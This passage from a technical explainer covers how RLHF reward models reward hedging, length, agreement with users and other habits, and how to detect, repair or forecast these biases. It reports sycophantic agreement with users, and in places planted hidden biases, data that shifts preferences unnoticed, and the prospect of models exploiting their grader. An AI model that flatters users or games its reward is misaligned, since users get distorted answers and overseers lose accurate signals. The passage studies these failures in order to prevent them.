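where α is the strength of the removal, usually 1. If the last layer takes a weighted sum, w · h, the effect on the score is

new reward = old reward − α × ( w · p ) × ( p · h )

The repair measures how strongly a reply points in the direction p and removes whatever the reward model added or deducted for it. It needs no retraining and, for most question sets, only a few hundred labelled examples.

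The repair worked very well for hedging on these tests. The fall in accuracy shrank from an average of 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. The repaired models also distinguished between answers they could and could not judge. On a test of academic knowledge, the leading model originally favoured the plain version of a correct answer over the hedged one in about 99% of cases, whether or not it could pick out the right answer. After the repair, it favoured the plain version in 65% of cases where it could pick out the right answer and 34% where it could not.

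The length repair raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% without lowering it on short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy ended up at about 46% on both, so it showed neither a length bias nor an ability to recognise correct solutions. Sensitivity to the order of the options fell significantly in three of the five models.

The hedging repair removed a penalty of more than 20 points, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after it. The average score therefore could not have revealed the penalty.

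The right strength, α, for removing the directions depends on the reward model. In one test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model favoured high confidence mainly where it was right. Removing the directions at full strength raised the correlation for one Skywork model from 0.18 to 0.39, but cut the leader's from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the leader's correlation stayed at its original level. A developer would need a separate set of labelled examples to choose α.

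The researchers' closest test to training was best-of-64 selection on general instructions and mathematics problems. For the instructions, they built a new length direction from the longest and shortest replies to each prompt. The average correlation between reward and length among replies to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In length-adjusted judgements, the selected replies improved for four reward models and got worse for AllenAI's. On mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa.

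An earlier length correction did much worse on this measure. It cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but the correlation among replies to the same prompt stayed at about 0.12. By the covariance rule, only differences between replies to the same prompt affect training, so a correction should lower the correlation among those replies.

### Why agreement was harder to remove

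The same repair failed for agreement. On academic knowledge questions, removing the agreement direction reduced how often the AllenAI model gave way to wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its rate of accepting correct suggestions also fell, from 83% to 37%. On mathematics questions, it gave way to wrong suggestions more often than before.

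This is unsurprising, because the researchers built the direction by comparing answers that matched the user's suggestion with answers that did not, whether or not the suggestion was right. Removing what the reward model adds for a match therefore also removes what it adds when the user is right. A useful repair would have to distinguish justified from unjustified agreement. When the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could do this using h, it did little better than chance for most of the reward models.

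They call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases, and agreement and model style "high-complexity" ones. The comparison behind these labels is uneven. For length, the classifier had to tell long replies from short ones, but for agreement it had to tell right agreement from wrong agreement, which requires knowing the answer. They did not try the repair for model style. They argue that removing a single direction can't work because style is entangled with content, but doing so made style nearly undetectable to their classifier in most of the reward models, much as it did for length. It is therefore unclear whether the repair would work for style.

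### Comparing the deduction with what people want

A contrast pair shows that a reward model raises or lowers the reward for some feature of a response, but not whether this is wrong. For questions with a known answer, a developer can check whether the model favours the correct response. For warmth, length or the number of questions in a response, a developer can show the same pairs to people and compare their votes with the model's rewards. The two are comparable because the Bradley-Terry model converts a difference in reward into a predicted share of votes.

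Suppose people choose the hedged version of a reply 40% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of −0.4. If the reward model deducts 2.0 for hedging, it predicts that they would choose that version only 12% of the time, turning a mild preference into a strong one. Singhal and colleagues found something similar with length in their experiments.

A reward model that agrees with voters may still have learned a preference the developer should not want. If people choose flattering replies 60% of the time and the model predicts 60%, it has learned its task correctly, but the developer still has to decide whether to reward flattery.

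### Searching without a suspect

Contrast pairs reveal only the preferences a tester thinks to check. OpenAI knew to search for goblins because users and staff had already noticed them. Several other methods look for preferences that nobody has identified yet.

The most exhaustive test is to score every possible reply, which is feasible if each reply is a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. In a small Gemma-based model, versions of "love" scored near the top, while "blacks" and "pathologist" scored near the bottom, about the same as "killers".

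Contrast pairs would have missed the result for pathologists, because no one would have thought to write a pair about them. The rankings differed greatly between reward models, even those from the same developer, and common words tended to score too high. Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores for words that refer to groups of people may be a side effect of training for harmlessness, presumably because such words often occur in replies that raters reject. They also compared the rankings with votes from a website where people choose between things that have Wikipedia pages, and report that the two align, apart from such biases.

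Ranking tokens is a good way to find strange scores, but it doesn't predict well how a dialogue model will converse. The model would rarely answer with most of these tokens, so a strange score may never affect training. Habits such as asking a question or hedging also need whole sentences. The researchers extended the search to longer sequences by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score, but unlike the token ranking, this method isn't guaranteed to check every possible response.

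Other methods start from the preference data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of votes into a short list of written principles and uses language models to test how well the principles explain the votes. A principle might read "prefer the reply that sounds more certain", and a developer can check the list for unwanted ones. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, also derives readable descriptions from preference data. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Constitutions to Control* that such methods reveal biases but do not correct them.

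An audit of votes can also miss what a reward model learns from them. The votes might favour confident replies only because those replies were more often correct, but a reward model could learn to reward confidence itself. A principle that explains the votes is therefore worth testing with a contrast pair, two replies that differ mainly in the relevant feature, to see whether the reward model responds to that feature.

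Reading the reward model itself is another possibility. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a network to re-express a language model's internal activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active for any reply. They then trained a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of these features:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

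Here z is how active a feature is, and w is its weight. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. A developer can read the weights and change one without affecting replies in which that feature is inactive.

The weakness of this method is in the feature descriptions. GPT-4o's description of the calculation feature also includes "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", which is too vague to predict what the reward model would reward in a conversation. A habit may also be spread over many features, each with a small weight. Contrast pairs are an easy way to check a description, for example by adding a calculation to a reply that has none and seeing whether the feature's activation and the reward score change.

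### Forecasting from the training data alone

A dataset can change a model's behaviour without containing any example of that behaviour, as happened with the neutral preference pairs that made a model more agreeable. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects without training the model on the data. They ran the training examples through the original model, averaged its internal activations, and added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions.

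Researchers designed datasets to make a model favour one of pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the United Kingdom, though the datasets did not mention any of them. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B for its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Target | Named before training | Named after training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
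| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

A keyword search and a language-model judge found nothing suspicious in the data, so predicting the right direction in three cases is an achievement. But the forecast for Reagan was far too low, and the forecast for New York City was in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of strengths and reported the best result for each case. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't choose the strength this way. The method doesn't need a suspicious example, but it does need a question that brings out the behaviour, so someone who never asked about animals would not discover the preference for pandas.

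These experiments all concerned data for supervised fine-tuning. A natural way to adapt the method to preference pairs would be to subtract the average activation of the rejected replies from that of the preferred ones, but the experiments do not show whether this would work.

### Rewards built from rubrics

Gaebler and colleagues build a reward from written criteria instead of searching a finished reward model for its preferences. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, a long description of how the model should behave. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores each reply on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

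The experiments used the 89 criteria that varied enough to matter. To set the weights, the researchers had a dialogue model rank candidate replies using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights that best reproduced its rankings. They did this separately for versions of Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. For Qwen it was close to zero, and for GPT-OSS it was negative. This incentive would not have been visible in an ordinary reward model, but here it was listed as a separate weight. The researchers replaced it with a penalty, picked the highest-scoring reply to each prompt from a fixed set, and fine-tuned the models on these replies. The models had to rate poems and mathematical solutions that the user claimed to like or dislike. After training with the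 penalty, their ratings depended much less on the user's stated opinion, including when they rated arguments, which were not part of the training.

Sycophancy is hard to score from a single reply, because the model might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. The grader therefore also gets fresh replies to a version of the prompt with that opinion removed, and checks whether the substance changes. The two prompts form a contrast pair.

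A rubric can also keep out an unnoticed bias in the preference labels. The researchers altered the labels so that they increasingly favoured recommending stereotypically female jobs to women and stereotypically male jobs to men. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and extended it to films. Models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric records whether a reply treats people differently by gender, but not whom the difference favours, so the reward had almost no way to represent the stereotype.

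For the same reason, a rubric does not measure habits it leaves out. If it has no criterion for asking questions, training can still make questions rarer when replies that contain them score lower on helpfulness. The weight of one criterion among 89 overlapping ones is also harder to interpret than a contrast pair, because part of a criterion's effect may appear in another's weight. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the models in these experiments never wrote replies to increase their own reward. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether stronger optimisation would teach them to exploit the grader.

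### A check before training

A developer can use a reward model to forecast how preference optimisation would change how often a behaviour occurs. The behaviour in this example is agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed, and all the numbers are invented.

The developer first draws replies from the SFT model, perhaps 64 to each of 200 prompts in which users state an opinion. The prompts should resemble those in the planned training run. A person or a program then labels each reply as agreeing with the user or not, without seeing the rewards. Labelling errors reduce the measured reward gap between agreeing replies and the rest. If a program mislabels one reply in ten, a true gap of 0.4 is measured as about 0.3.

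Next, the reward model scores all the replies. Suppose the SFT model agrees in 30% of its replies to every prompt, and agreeing replies score 0.4 higher than others. By the formula derived earlier, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.4β). The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.95 at β = 2, a rate of 49%, and to 3.2 at β = 5, a rate of 76%.

These forecasts assume that reward is constant among agreeing replies and constant among the rest. The table shows how much depends on the details.

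| Situation | Rate at β = 2 | Rate at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.4, constant rewards, 30% agreement on every prompt | 49% | 76% |
| The same, but the true gap is 0.3 | 44% | 66% |
| The same, but the true gap is 0.5 | 54% | 84% |
| Gap of 0.4, but 60% agreement on half of the prompts and none on the others | 38% | 46% |
| Gap of 0.4, but rewards vary more among replies that do not agree | 30% | 2% |

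In the fourth row, training can't raise agreement on prompts where the SFT model never agrees, so the developer should make a forecast for each prompt and average the results.

The last row assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for agreeing replies and 0.8 for the others. The odds then change by a factor of

exp( β × gap + β² × ( s₁² − s₀² ) / 2 )

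where s₁ and s₀ are the two standard deviations. The second term grows with the square of β, so at β = 5 the best of the replies that do not agree crowd out the agreeing ones despite their lower average. If the two groups vary equally, the second term is zero and the simple forecast holds.

It is therefore better to skip the average gap and apply the exact covariance rule to the weights of the sampled replies, prompt by prompt. The developer should also check how many replies the forecast really rests on, which is roughly

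effective number = ( sum of weights )² / sum of squared weights

For the varied group in the last row, 1,000 replies give an effective sample size of about 77 at β = 2. At β = 5, a handful of replies would determine the forecast, making it useless.

β, the weight on the KL penalty, has to match the reward model's scale. On RewardBench 2, the average difference between correct and incorrect replies is 10.7 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.8 for AllenAI's. With the same β, the Skywork model would push a policy much harder unless the developer rescaled its rewards.

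Contrast pairs help to explain a gap in scores. Suppose agreeing replies score 0.4 higher in the sample, but adding agreement to an otherwise identical reply doesn't change its score. The higher scores then probably come from something that accompanies agreement, such as warmth, and a repair should target that instead.

### Confirming the forecast

Best-of-N is a first test that takes little compute. The developer applies it to fresh replies to new prompts and labels the selected replies. With constant rewards, best-of-2 would raise agreement from 30% to 51% and best-of-4 to 76%, close to the forecasts for β = 2 and β = 5. With varied rewards, the results can be quite different from those forecasts. If rewards in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-2 raises agreement only to 35%, while the forecast for β = 2 remains 49%. The developer should therefore calculate a separate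 best-of-N forecast from the first sample and compare the test result with it.

A match shows that the gap extends beyond the first sample. It doesn't show what training will do, since results on the poem test by Sharma and colleagues moved in opposite directions under best-of-N and reinforcement learning. To find out, the developer needs to do a short training run with the intended algorithm, rewards and prompts, and measure the rate at several checkpoints.

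A short run will usually fall short of the forecast because the policy has not converged, but the size of the change is still informative. If agreement rises from 30% to 36%, its odds have grown by a factor of 1.31, which is the change expected with a gap of 0.4 and a β of 0.7. The developer can repeat the calculation for other behaviours, such as asking questions or hedging. If most of them give a β of about 0.7 but agreement gives 3, something other than the measured gap is driving agreement up.

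A second training run with the repaired reward model and everything else unchanged would show whether the repair works. The developer should also use that run to measure behaviours the repair did not target. *One Bias After Another* warns that unwanted features are often correlated with each other and with quality, so correcting one may redirect training towards another. For example, a reward model that stops rewarding length might start rewarding lists.

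### Where the forecast fails

When training uses several rewards, the gap between two replies' scores has to be calculated from the weighted total. An agreeing reply may gain 0.4 from the preference reward model but lose 0.6 on prompts where a program checks the facts. Training would then reduce agreement on those prompts and increase it on others. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows the risk of testing each reward separately.

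The forecast also can't predict a habit that spreads from one kind of prompt to another, as creature words did in ChatGPT, so the short training run should include test prompts on which the reward was neutral towards the habit or discouraged it. To test whether agreement spreads, these could be questions that state no opinion, or a business plan that deserves criticism.

The hardest failure to guard against is a change in a behaviour that nobody thought to label. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, offer a partial remedy that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions read the same ordinary web text, and at each position the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most:

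change for a token = its score in the tuned model − its score in the original model

It then counts which tokens appear in these lists most often. A model that researchers had fine-tuned on false facts about baking gave a higher score to "cake" even in unrelated text. In models with deliberately planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases, without any prior suspicion of what the biases were. By comparison, Kocher and colleagues describe an auditing exercise in which some teams worked for tens of hours without finding a model's hidden biases.

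The method would probably have found goblins if it had been applied to the checkpoints of a short training run. It is less suited to conversational habits, which often have no characteristic word. It also lists only tokens that have become more likely, so it would miss a fall in the number of questions unless the developer swapped the two models to find tokens that had become less likely. Even then, someone would have to recognise that a lower score for question marks meant the model was asking fewer questions.
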